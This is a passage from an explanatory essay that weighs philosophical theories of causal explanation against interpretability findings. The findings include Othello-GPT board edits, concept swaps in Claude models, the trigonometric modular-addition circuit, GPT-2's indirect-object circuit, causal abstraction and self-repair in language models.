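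One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The "spider" direction was active in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activity along "spider" with the activity along "ant" and changed nothing else, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 prompts with an unspoken step like this one, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

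Gurnee and colleagues tested whether swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer only because the "spider" direction contains a bit of "8" and the "ant" direction a bit of "6". They did this by also swapping the directions for the answers themselves. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model identifies the animal before it works out the number of legs.

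Swapping "France" for "China" likewise changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across sixteen types of question, including some about months, animals and numbers, such swaps gave the predicted answer in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Most failures came when the original word's direction was only weakly active before the swap.

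Another experiment is especially useful for comparing the theories. The researchers showed the model a passage in Spanish and gave it one of four tasks: name the language, answer a question that depends on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or say whether the passage changes language partway through. The "Spanish" direction was active about equally often in all four. When the researchers replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one, the model named French as the language, and the author it named changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in Spanish and still detected a French sentence inserted into the passage. The results were nearly the same for all eight passages they tried.

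The researchers made this swap only in the question, so the model could have picked up the language again from the passage. In an experiment on line lengths, they made a similar swap at every position. This swap changed the length the model reported, in one case from 46 characters to 65, but not where the model broke its lines. However, number words were almost never active while the model was breaking lines, so there was little to swap. Both experiments suggest that the model continues a text using information in some other form, which Gurnee and colleagues did not identify.

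### The verdicts

In the table, "yes" means the theory counts the internal feature as relevant to the output. Cummins's column instead shows whether the finding helps break an ability down into simpler ones.

| Finding | Salmon | Woodward | Strevens | Craver | Cummins | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes read the board in Othello-GPT | yes | not shown | not shown | half the test | no | whether the moves depend on the board |
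| Editing the board changes the moves | yes | yes | yes, with a gap in the story | yes | partly | how the later layers get from the board to the moves |
| Amplifying the bridge feature changes the answers | no data at that strength | yes, for the amplified answers | yes, for the amplified answers | yes, but only at an abnormal strength | no | what the feature does at normal strengths |
| Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes 8 to 6 | yes | yes | yes, with a gap in the story | yes | partly | how the model identifies the animal and finds the number of legs |
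| Swapping "Spanish" for "French" leaves the continuation in Spanish | yes | no | no | no | no | what keeps the continuation in Spanish |
| h is always 1, and setting it to 0 changes the output | no | yes | yes, as part of a cancellation | no | yes, given the formula | why a network would have such a component |

The table has no column for Lewis because he would accept any feature as a piece of the output's causal history if removing or altering it changed the output. Woodward asks for slightly more, a rule that also covers other cases. The Othello edits easily meet this standard, because we can use the rules of Othello to predict what the network will do after any change to the board. The bridge feature barely meets it, because we can predict that turning the feature up will produce more talk about the bridge, but not much else.

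Strevens and Cummins both require more than dependence for an explanation. For Strevens, the causal story has to lead all the way to the outcome, and in the Othello and spider cases nobody can yet fill in the steps from the feature to the answer. How serious that gap is depends on how much detail the story needs. Cummins would count both findings as partly explanatory, because tracking a board is a simpler ability than predicting legal moves, and identifying an animal is simpler than answering the whole question. He would not count the bridge feature as explanatory at all. Saying that a model talks about the bridge because its bridge feature is active is close to saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which just means a power to cause sleep.

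Salmon's theory can't distinguish between two of the tasks in the Spanish experiment. In both, a Spanish passage activates the "Spanish" direction, and the model gives a Spanish answer or continuation. The answer depends on that direction when the model names the language, but the continuation doesn't when the model continues the passage. The observed frequencies look alike in both tasks, so only the swap reveals this difference.

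Screening off doesn't distinguish the two tasks, because the language of the passage screens off the direction in both. If a network always gives the same output for the same input, the complete input screens off almost every internal feature, including those the output depends on. The table therefore uses a lenient version of Salmon's test, which compares ordinary runs without specifying the exact input.

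The theories agree most about the Othello edits and the spider swap. In both, the feature varies with the input, changing the feature changes the output, and what it supposedly represents predicts the new output. The last point matters because an arbitrary disturbance might well have changed the answer from 8, but would be unlikely to change it to 6, the number of legs on an ant. Following Harding, Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* lists three similar conditions for activity to represent something: it carries information about the thing, it influences behaviour in a way that fits the task, and it can misrepresent the thing. The edited boards meet all three, though the researchers had to cause the errors themselves.

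### A component that never varies

Suppose the small network's four inputs are equally common and h is always 1. The output is then 1 whenever x₁ is 1, which is half the time. Because h is 1 in every run, conditioning on h = 1 leaves this probability unchanged, so Salmon's test counts h as irrelevant. Craver's test does too, because nothing about the task changes h. But if a researcher sets h to 0 on the input (1, 1), the output falls from 1 to 0, so Woodward counts h as a cause.

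The theories disagree because they concern different changes. Salmon considers only differences that occur in ordinary runs, and Craver requires the component to respond to the task. Woodward also considers changes that happen only when a researcher makes them. As with Lewis's trip to Melbourne, h can be a cause of the output on (1, 1) without explaining why the output differs between inputs.

Strevens's procedure gives a more informative answer. If we delete the statement that h is 1, the remaining statements no longer entail that the output is 1, so h makes a difference. But we can replace "h is 1" and "the network subtracts 1" with the vaguer statement that the two constants cancel. The output still follows, as it would if h were 5 and the network subtracted 5. The cancellation therefore matters, rather than the particular value of h. Cummins, too, would want to know about h's role in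 this cancellation.

### Neuron, direction or population

The same output can depend on a single neuron, on a direction that mixes several neurons, and on the exact activity of a whole population of neurons. All three may then be causes, but proportionality is a criterion for which one explains the output best.

Suppose a later layer adds three neurons, each either 0 or 1, and the network outputs "mine" if the total is at least 2. On the current input the neurons are 1, 1 and 0, so the output is "mine". The total is a simple example of a direction.

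| Candidate cause | Does the network always answer "mine" when it is present? | Does the network refrain when it is absent? |
|---|---|---|
| The first neuron is 1 | no | no |
| The total is at least 2 | yes | yes |
| The neurons are exactly 1, 1 and 0 | yes | no |

By proportionality, the direction is the best answer, as "red" was for the pigeon. In this run, setting the first neuron to 0 would change the answer, so an ablation would correctly show a dependence on that neuron. But the answer could also be "mine" with that neuron at 0, if the other two neurons were both 1. This result depends on how the later layer works. If the layer didn't use the other two neurons, the single neuron would be the best answer, and if it responded only to the exact pattern 1, 1, 0, the population would be. Researchers therefore can't use proportionality to decide in advance which unit to study.

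Gurnee and colleagues compared candidates in this way in an experiment. For each unspoken concept, such as China, they averaged the model's activations over prompts that implied it and subtracted the average for all the concepts. They split the result into a part built from the word directions and a remainder. The part built from word directions accounted for about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it for another concept's changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer as predicted in 28% of prompts. That fell to 6% when the researchers also stopped the remainder from reactivating the concept's word directions. So most of the activity that goes with "China" seems to be like the exact shade of red, at least for these questions. The smaller part isn't a perfectly proportional cause either, since swapping it didn't change the answer as predicted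 in 39% of the prompts.

A candidate can also be too small because it covers only one layer. Nanda and colleagues could reliably change Othello-GPT's predictions only if they edited enough of its layers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) notes that editing a single layer has some effect, but controlling the model's representation of the board may require editing more than one, because several layers both build that representation and use it. So the most proportional cause of a move is probably a set of directions across several layers.

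Proportionality also applies to what a feature represents. How a black disc affects which moves are legal depends on whose turn it is, but "mine" and "yours" have the same significance on every turn, so they are better terms for explaining Othello-GPT's moves. But proportionality can only rank the candidates that someone has thought of, and Li and colleagues had tried only black and white.

### Neurons as reasons

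In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) propose interpreting a neuron as a reason to believe something, such as that a picture shows the digit 3. They start with a list of possible situations, for instance 1,024 pictures with their correct labels. A neuron's reasons vector is the list of its activations in those situations. They treat a proposition as the set of situations in which it is true.

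To find out how strongly a neuron speaks for a proposition, they start with a probability for each situation, multiply it by e raised to the neuron's activation there, and rescale the results to add up to 1. Situations in which the neuron is more active thus become more probable. The strength of the reason is

strength = ½ log(new odds of the proposition / old odds of the proposition)

A positive strength means that the neuron speaks for the proposition, and a negative one that it speaks against it.

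We can work this out for the small network, using its four inputs as the situations and "the output is 1" as the proposition.

| How the network computes h | Old odds that y is 1 | New odds | Strength of h as a reason | Effect of setting h to 0 on (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| copy of x₂ | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 1 |
| copy of x₁ | 1 | 2.72 | 0.5 | 1 |

The ablation has the same effect in all three networks, but the strengths differ. If h is always 1, the formula multiplies every probability by the same number, and rescaling restores the old probabilities. So a constant neuron is not a reason for any proposition, even if the output depends on it completely.

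A neuron can also be a reason for an output, in this sense, without causing it. Suppose a neuron is active exactly when a picture shows a 3, but all its outgoing weights are zero. Its activity is a strong reason to believe that the picture shows a 3, but it has no effect on the network's answer, just as the barometer has no effect on the weather. Hornischer and Leitgeb's reasons therefore also differ from Skow's, which are reasons why an event occurred and are usually its causes. They are closer to Hempel's grounds for expecting an outcome and to Salmon's statistical relevance.

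Neurons that are evidence for or against a digit can still influence the network's answer, and Hornischer and Leitgeb tested whether they do in LeNet, a classic network for recognising handwritten digits. They took the twenty neurons in one layer that were the strongest evidence against the correct digit and pushed their activations far in the opposite direction. This changed the answer every time for every digit except 1. That result is fairly weak evidence of influence, because such a large disturbance might change the answer whatever the neurons represented. They also tried to produce a particular wrong answer by making a similar change to the twenty neurons that were the strongest evidence for it. This worked about 60% of the time, except for the digits 3, 4 and 9. An unrelated disturbance would seldom produce the chosen digit that often, so many of the neurons in LeNet that are evidence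 for a digit probably also influence whether the network answers with that digit.

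## What does a circuit add to a detected dependence?

The finding that Othello-GPT's moves depend on its internal board doesn't explain how the later layers get from the board to the moves. The spider swap left a similar gap. In a few networks, researchers have worked out most of the missing steps. The most complete account is of a small transformer that can do only one kind of sum.

### Adding on a circle

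Modular addition works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 is 2 because the count starts again after 12. In general, (a + b) mod p is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do this for p = 113. It receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and scores each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got nearly all the others right too.

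They then worked out the method from the weights and activations. The network treats each number as an angle. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. Going up by p adds a whole number of turns, which leaves the angle where it was, just as adding p leaves a remainder unchanged. So the network can add numbers by adding angles, using identities from school trigonometry:

1. Turn the inputs into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
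2. Combine their products to get cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. Score each possible answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
4. Add up the scores from several frequencies.

If c is the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of p, so the angle in step 3 is a whole number of turns and its cosine is 1, while every wrong answer scores lower.

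If p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, the answer should be 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7. For k = 1, w is about 51.4 degrees. The cosine and sine for 3 are −0.90 and 0.43, and those for 5 are −0.22 and −0.97. Step 2 turns these into 0.62 and 0.78, the cosine and sine of 51.4 degrees, which is the angle that stands for 1. Step 3 then gives the first row of scores below. The second row adds the scores for k = 2.

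| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 1 and k = 2 together | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than its neighbours. With two, the margin grows to 1.60, because both waves peak at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere. Additional frequencies matter much more in a network with 113 possible answers, because at any single frequency the runner-up scores about 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer.

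### The evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues rewrote the table that turns their network's input numbers into activations as a sum of waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had noticeable strength, and the later layers made significant use of five of them (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

Step 2 allows a more demanding check, because the identity for the cosine needs two products with equal and opposite weights. The researchers found the direction in the MLP's activations that feeds the cosine part of the output at k = 14, and measured what the network computes along it. The two largest terms were 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) and −43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb), a closer match in weights than periodic features alone would give reason to expect. There are ten such directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, and the formula in step 2 accounted for between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance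 along each.

They also replaced parts of the network with the formulas and measured its loss, the error score that training reduces. Of the 512 neurons in the MLP, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formula's values raised the loss by 3%. Replacing all the final scores with a weighted sum of five cosines lowered the loss from 0.00000024 to about a fifth of that. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, and removing everything except those five cut it by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the MLP's activations raised the loss to 5.27, worse than guessing at random.

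The reductions in loss slightly weaken the claim to have described the network, because an exact description would perform exactly as well as the network. The network also does something else that slightly hurts its performance, and the simple formula fits 79 neurons poorly. But the five cosines account for 95% of the variance in the scores, and it would be hard to argue that the network gets its answers in some other way.

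A researcher who knows only that removing k = 14 raises the loss has detected a dependence but can't tell whether another frequency would have worked just as well. The algorithm shows that it could have, because 113 is prime and the identities hold for every k from 1 to 112. In Strevens's terms, having a handful of frequencies whose waves cancel at the wrong answers makes the difference, while the particular frequency, like the exact momentum of Anna's ball, does not.

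The algorithm also predicts what will go wrong after an ablation. In the example with p = 7, removing k = 2 leaves 0 and 2 as the closest rivals to the right answer, while removing k = 1 leaves 4 and 5, each with a score of 0.62. Because the identities hold for every pair, the algorithm also explains why the network is right about pairs that were not in its training data. A list of ablation results, however long, would record that success without explaining it.

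Researchers have since used this account to understand other networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that does the sums with pictures of numbers. Networks trained on multiplication seemed to be an exception because they appeared to use nearly every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this appearance to analyzing the networks with the wrong waves. Every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 when we count mod 7. For instance, 3 is 3¹ and 5 is 3⁵, so 3 × 5 is 3⁶, which is 1. Multiplying numbers therefore means adding their exponents, and when the analysis uses waves in the exponents, only a few frequencies matter. Ablating ordinary frequencies one at a time would probably have revealed many real dependences without showing how the networks multiply.

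### Who gets the drink?

GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, learned from ordinary text to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It favours "Mary" over "John" 99.3% of the time. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the components responsible in *Interpretability in the Wild*, and found a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. They claim that these heads find the names in the sentence, drop any name that occurs twice and output the one that is left.

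They sorted the heads into seven classes.

| Class of heads | Role |
|---|---|
| Previous token | copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token | look back from the second "John" to the first, and write down its position |
| Induction | do the same job, using what the previous token heads copied |
| S-inhibition | carry that position to the end of the sentence, and turn the name movers away from it |
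| Name mover | look back at the names, and copy the one they attend to into the output |
| Negative name mover | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | take over if a researcher removes the name movers |

The researchers worked backwards from the output, starting with the heads that affect it directly, then finding the heads that affect those, and so on. At each step they used a form of patching that changes what one component sends to another without changing what it sends elsewhere. This shows which heads affect which others, but they needed further tests to find out what each head does. For example, they showed that the name movers copy names by calculating what each would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

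The S-inhibition heads are the best example of how identifying a component's role adds to detecting a dependence on it. Patching these heads shows that the answer depends on them, but they could be passing on either the name to avoid ("John") or the position to avoid (wherever "John" first appeared). Wang and colleagues separated the two by replacing the heads' activations with those from altered sentences. If the first clause becomes "When John and Mary went to the store", the repeated name is still John but its first position has changed. The model's preference for "Mary" changed as follows.

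| What the patched heads carry | Score for "Mary" minus score for "John" |
|---|---|
| right name, right position | 3.55 |
| wrong name, right position | 1.77 |
| right name, wrong position | −0.99 |
| wrong name, wrong position | −3.16 |

The name and position signals both matter, but position matters more. When the name signal is right but the position signal is wrong, the model ranks "John" higher. The heads mostly pass on information about a position in the sentence, which can't be inferred from the size of their ablation effect.

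The circuit's explanation also depends on a contrast, as with Lewis's trip to Melbourne. It explains why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", but not why the model outputs a name at all. When the researchers removed a head, they replaced its output with an average over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. Those sentences also lead up to a name, so the average keeps any information that a name should come next. The average probability of "Mary" is only 49%, so other words take a large share. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small's accuracy on the task is 79.7%, presumably because any word other than the right name counts as a mistake.

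### Three tests for a circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging whether they had found the right set of heads. All three use F, the average difference between the two names' scores.

Faithfulness requires the circuit on its own to do about as well as the whole model. F was 3.56 for the whole model. Replacing every head outside the circuit with its average lowered F by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance.

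A faithful circuit can still leave out half the story. Suppose that a model contains two identical circuits and needs only one of them to get the right answer. Either would pass the first test alone, though the model uses both. Completeness deals with this by requiring the circuit and the model to stay similar when researchers remove the same heads from each. For every set K of heads in the circuit, the following difference should be small:

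incompleteness = |F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)|

There are far too many sets to try them all. The difference was small when the researchers removed heads at random or one class at a time. But when they searched for sets that maximized the difference, it reached 3.09, nearly all of the original 3.56. Most of those sets mixed heads from several classes in ways that made no obvious sense. The model evidently has other ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

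The minimality test checks whether every head in the circuit is needed. A head passes if, after some set of other heads has been removed, removing it too clearly changes F. All 26 heads passed, but for some of them the change was as little as 1% of the original score.

Faithfulness is the least informative of the three. A simpler circuit without the negative and backup name movers had an F within 0.1 of the whole model's, which made it more faithful than the full circuit. Yet removing heads at random or by class easily showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, while the full circuit passed those tests. Both did about equally badly in the search for the worst sets. A high faithfulness score shows that a set of heads is enough to produce the behaviour under one kind of ablation, which is another detected dependence, though a larger one.

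The account has acknowledged gaps. It doesn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. It also leaves out the MLPs. The model can usually do without any one MLP after the first layer, but it fails if all of those are removed.

A circuit can still predict mistakes. If the model finds the answer by looking for a repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. The researchers tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift. The model then preferred "John" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. A third "John" in the same place had no such effect, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the errors. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found this trick without the circuit. They also don't fully know why the prediction was correct, because the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" in these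 passages, which their analysis doesn't cover.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Both of these circuits come from small models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, built from 30 million features that are easier to interpret than neurons. For a given prompt, they then graphed which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. The substitute doesn't match the model exactly, so the graph is a hypothesis, which they tested by changing the same features in the original model.

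On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph has two main paths. One is approximate. Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other path is exact but handles only the last digit. A feature that works like an entry in an addition table, active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. Combining the two paths gives 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The first path can therefore be off by several units without causing a mistake.

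When asked how it got the answer, the model describes a different method, the one people learn at school, in which it added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the graph for that conversation contains the same features as before, and no carrying. The model's explanation is evidence of how people explain sums in its training data, but little evidence of how it did this one.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the "6 + 9" feature is also useful outside written sums, as it should be if it works like an entry in an addition table. In a table of astronomical observations, it was active where the model had to predict the end time of a measurement that began at minute 6. Earlier measurements had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the model predicted minute 45. The feature was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. The first volume came out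 in 1960, so a volume's year is its number plus 1959, and the model predicted 1995.

In the citation example, the researchers swapped the "6 + 9" feature for one that responds to two numbers ending in 9. The model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit of a sum. Suppressing the feature also changed the prediction. As with the spider and the ant, though, the swap is more informative, because the researchers could work out the new digit from the feature's proposed role.

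The graph does not show how the model determines that a citation calls for addition, or which numbers to add. It also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attends to some tokens and not others. It has these gaps even though it is one of the method's successes. The researchers got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The one-quarter figure is a rough estimate of how often they felt they had learned something, so it doesn't measure how much of the model anyone understands.

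### When does an algorithm describe a network?

All three accounts match a network to a much simpler procedure. A list of the network's own arithmetic would be accurate, but people can't understand it, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction*. The simpler procedure may give the same answers as the network but reach them in a different way, so researchers need a standard for deciding whether the network carries it out.

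Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, offer a standard that combines Woodward's interventions with a translation between two levels of detail. They treat both the network and the simple procedure as causal models, in which each variable is calculated from others. A translation turns states of the network into states of the procedure, and interventions on the network into interventions on the procedure. The procedure is a causal abstraction of the network if the following holds for every intervention that the translation covers:

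translate(run the changed network) = run(the procedure with the translated change)

We can change the network, run it and then simplify the result, or we can simplify first and then run the procedure with the matching change. Both orders must give the same outcome.

Their example is a puzzle that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike in being matched or mismatched. A pair of squares and a pair of circles get a "yes" because both pairs match. A square with a circle and a star with a moon also get a "yes" because neither pair matches. If only one pair matches, the answer is "no".

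A simple circuit can solve this with three XNOR gates, each of which outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. Every object is coded as 0 or 1. The first gate compares the first pair and outputs B₁, the second compares the other pair and outputs B₂, and the third compares B₁ with B₂ and outputs the answer, C.

The network that Geiger and colleagues compare with this circuit contains nothing that looks like a gate. Its first layer has four units:

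h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

Let d = h₁ + h₂ and e = h₃ + h₄, so that d is 1 if the first pair differs and 0 if it matches, and e does the same for the second pair. A second layer combines these, and the output is

y = ReLU(ReLU(d − e) + ReLU(e − d) − 0.99d − 0.99e)

If exactly one pair differs, y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, and otherwise it is 0. Under the translation, B₁ is 1 when h₁ equals h₂, B₂ is 1 when h₃ equals h₄, and C is 1 when y is 0. The second layer has no counterpart in the circuit. Here are both routes for some interventions on the first two units.

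| Input | Change to h₁ and h₂ | y | y translated into C | Matching change to B₁ | C in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | none | 0.01 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | set to 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 | set to 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | set to 1 and 0 | 0.01 | 0 | set to 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 0 | set to 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | set to 0 | 1 |

The fourth and sixth columns agree in every row. The circuit also explains ablation results that would otherwise look erratic. Setting h₁ and h₂ to 0 reverses the answer on the input 1, 0, 1, 1 but has no effect on 0, 0, 1, 1. Both units are 0 when the first pair matches, so the ablation gives the rest of the network the same values it would get from a matching pair. It can therefore change the answer only when the first pair doesn't match.

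The circuit and the network can disagree if a researcher sets h₁ and h₂ both to 1, which translates to a matched first pair. If the second pair also matches, the circuit's answer is "yes", but y is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means "no". The definition leaves this case out because no input makes both units 1. As with the bridge feature at ten times its normal strength, we learn little from it about what the network ordinarily does.

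A person designed this network, so its units fall into clear groups. When Geiger and other colleagues studied a network that had learned the puzzle through training, they couldn't find groups of neurons that matched B₁ and B₂. They found a match only after rotating the activation space to look at directions instead of single neurons.

### Why explanation needs generalisation

Allowing any translation makes the standard too easy to meet. For example, a second circuit calculates the final answer from all four objects in a single step. It also checks whether the first pair matches but doesn't use the result, so changing that result alone has no effect on the answer. Geiger and colleagues show that the three-gate circuit is still an abstraction of this one under a suitable translation, in which "setting B₁ to 0" means changing the unused result and also rewriting the step that calculates the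 answer.

Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that the problem is general. If a network solves a task and meets a few mild conditions, and translations can be as complicated as we like, then the network implements every algorithm for that task. In practice, they struggled to find these translations. Even so, we learn very little from a claim that a network implements an algorithm unless the claim comes with some limit on the translation.

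One could require the translations to be simple, such as rotations. Geiger and colleagues are reluctant to build this into the definition, because some networks store information in more complicated ways. They accept that the second circuit implements the first in a minimal sense, but say that not every such claim explains much. They think an abstraction is about as much as we could ask for if we wanted to explain only one fixed set of inputs and outputs, in one network at one time. That seems to concede too much, because the idle check in the second circuit is irrelevant to the answer on Woodward's ordinary test, whether or not anyone cares about new inputs.

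Their positive argument is stronger. We rarely want to explain such a fixed set, because researchers see only a small sample of what a system does, they want to know how it will behave after further training, and most tasks have no complete list of cases. Suppose a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces. If she compares each pair and then compares the results, and she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should solve it with arrows too. If she fails, whatever in her mind seemed to represent "these two are the same" represented something narrower.

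This works with a network only if the new inputs activate the same internal variables as the old ones. There is some reason to expect that when the translation follows how the network processes information, but not when the translation is contrived, because a contrived one was chosen to fit the cases already seen. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with simple, linear translations helped to predict how a model would do on altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

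Generalisation may also be a reason to prefer a slightly inaccurate account. Suppose a network follows the three-gate circuit except that it treats one mismatched pair as a match. A circuit that includes this exception would describe the network perfectly, but then we couldn't call anything the network does a mistake. With the simpler circuit, we can say that the network misrepresents that pair and therefore gives the wrong answer. Geiger and colleagues suggest that simpler algorithms may also predict new cases better, though that depends on the exception being isolated and not the first sign of a different rule.

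By this standard, the "6 + 9" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku does well, since it has the same role in sums, astronomical tables and citations. The modular addition algorithm covers thousands of pairs that were not in the training data, but the network accepts only 113 numbers, so the algorithm can't be tested on anything like the arrows. The circuit for "Mary and John" does worst, because its discoverers can't explain what happens when a second "Mary" is added.

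## Where do learned circuits blur the distinction?

When GPT-2 small chooses "Mary" over "John", the backup name mover heads contribute very little. They take over much of the ordinary name movers' function only after a researcher removes those heads. Training produced these backups without anyone designing them, along with other arrangements that make it hard to say what an output depends on or which explanation of the dependence is right.

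### Backup components and Ben's ball

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a certain athlete plays, and replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. In one example they ablated layer 18, and layer 20 then raised the original answer's score more than it had before. Late MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less. These changes were strongest in the middle layers, where together they made up for about 70% of the loss in the answer's score.

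Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same thing for single attention heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount it adds to the right word's score by itself, without going through any later component. They define

self-repair = change in the final score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the score, but ablating it lowers the final score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Heads in the later layers of many models showed some self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the score ended up higher than before the ablation.

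Some of this compensation comes from LayerNorm rather than from a backup component. Before a language model turns its running total into scores, LayerNorm divides the total by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by less and the remaining contributions count for more. Suppose the right word's score is 10 and the head contributes 0.5 of it. If ablating the head makes the divisor 2% smaller, the remaining 9.5 grows to about 9.69, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm may account for around 30% of the self-repair of direct effects.

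Philosophers call the general problem preemption. The backup heads are like Ben's ball, which would have broken the window if Anna's had missed. Woodward holds fixed the fact that Ben's ball didn't hit the glass. A researcher can similarly ablate a component while freezing every later component, including the backups, at its original activation. This measures the component's direct effect, whereas an ordinary ablation measures its total effect, which also includes the later components' responses.

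Freezing the backups doesn't resolve every case, as two toy networks from McGrath and colleagues show. In both, a component x copies the input, a later component f responds to x, and the output is y = x + f. In the first network, f is 0 unless x doesn't match the input, in which case f supplies the missing value. In the second, f always cancels x. The table gives the results when the input is 1.

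| Network | x | f | y | y with x set to 0 | y with x set to 0 and f frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f is a backup | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| f erases x | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Ablating x has a total effect of 0 and a direct effect of −1 in both networks, but x produces the whole output of the first network and contributes nothing overall to the second. A researcher has to look at what f does in the undamaged network to tell the two apart. Freezing can also hide a real contribution. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they work mainly through later layers.

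Compensation therefore reverses the usual order of research, which is to detect a dependence and then explain it. A researcher may need to know which heads would replace a name mover before they can tell whether the answer depends on it in the relevant sense. McGrath and colleagues suggest that Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality, which was built partly to handle cases like Anna and Ben, could help assign responsibility. They also note that compensation is usually incomplete, so most ablations still give some signal.

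Ablating one component at a time can miss a cause even when no other component compensates. If Anna's and Ben's balls hit a window together, each hard enough to break it, the window would still have broken if only one of them had thrown. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns that standard methods will systematically miss such causes. Freezing the other components doesn't help, because the second cause is already active, so the researcher has to ablate both together.

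### Dependences that don't add up

Mueller also points out that dependence doesn't always carry through a chain of causes. In an example from Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder, and the survival depended on the ducking, but the survival didn't depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have survived without it. Mueller expects this to be common in neural networks, where there are usually many paths between two components.

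A search that keeps only the components that affect the output can therefore leave out part of the explanation. Marks and colleagues found a circuit that Pythia-70M, a very small language model, uses to continue numbered lists. It included a feature for "the next item in a sequence", but nothing earlier in the circuit led to that feature. Mueller ran the same search to explain that feature instead of the model's output. This time the circuit contained features for particular numbers, which led to features for lists of numbers and then to features for increasing sequences.

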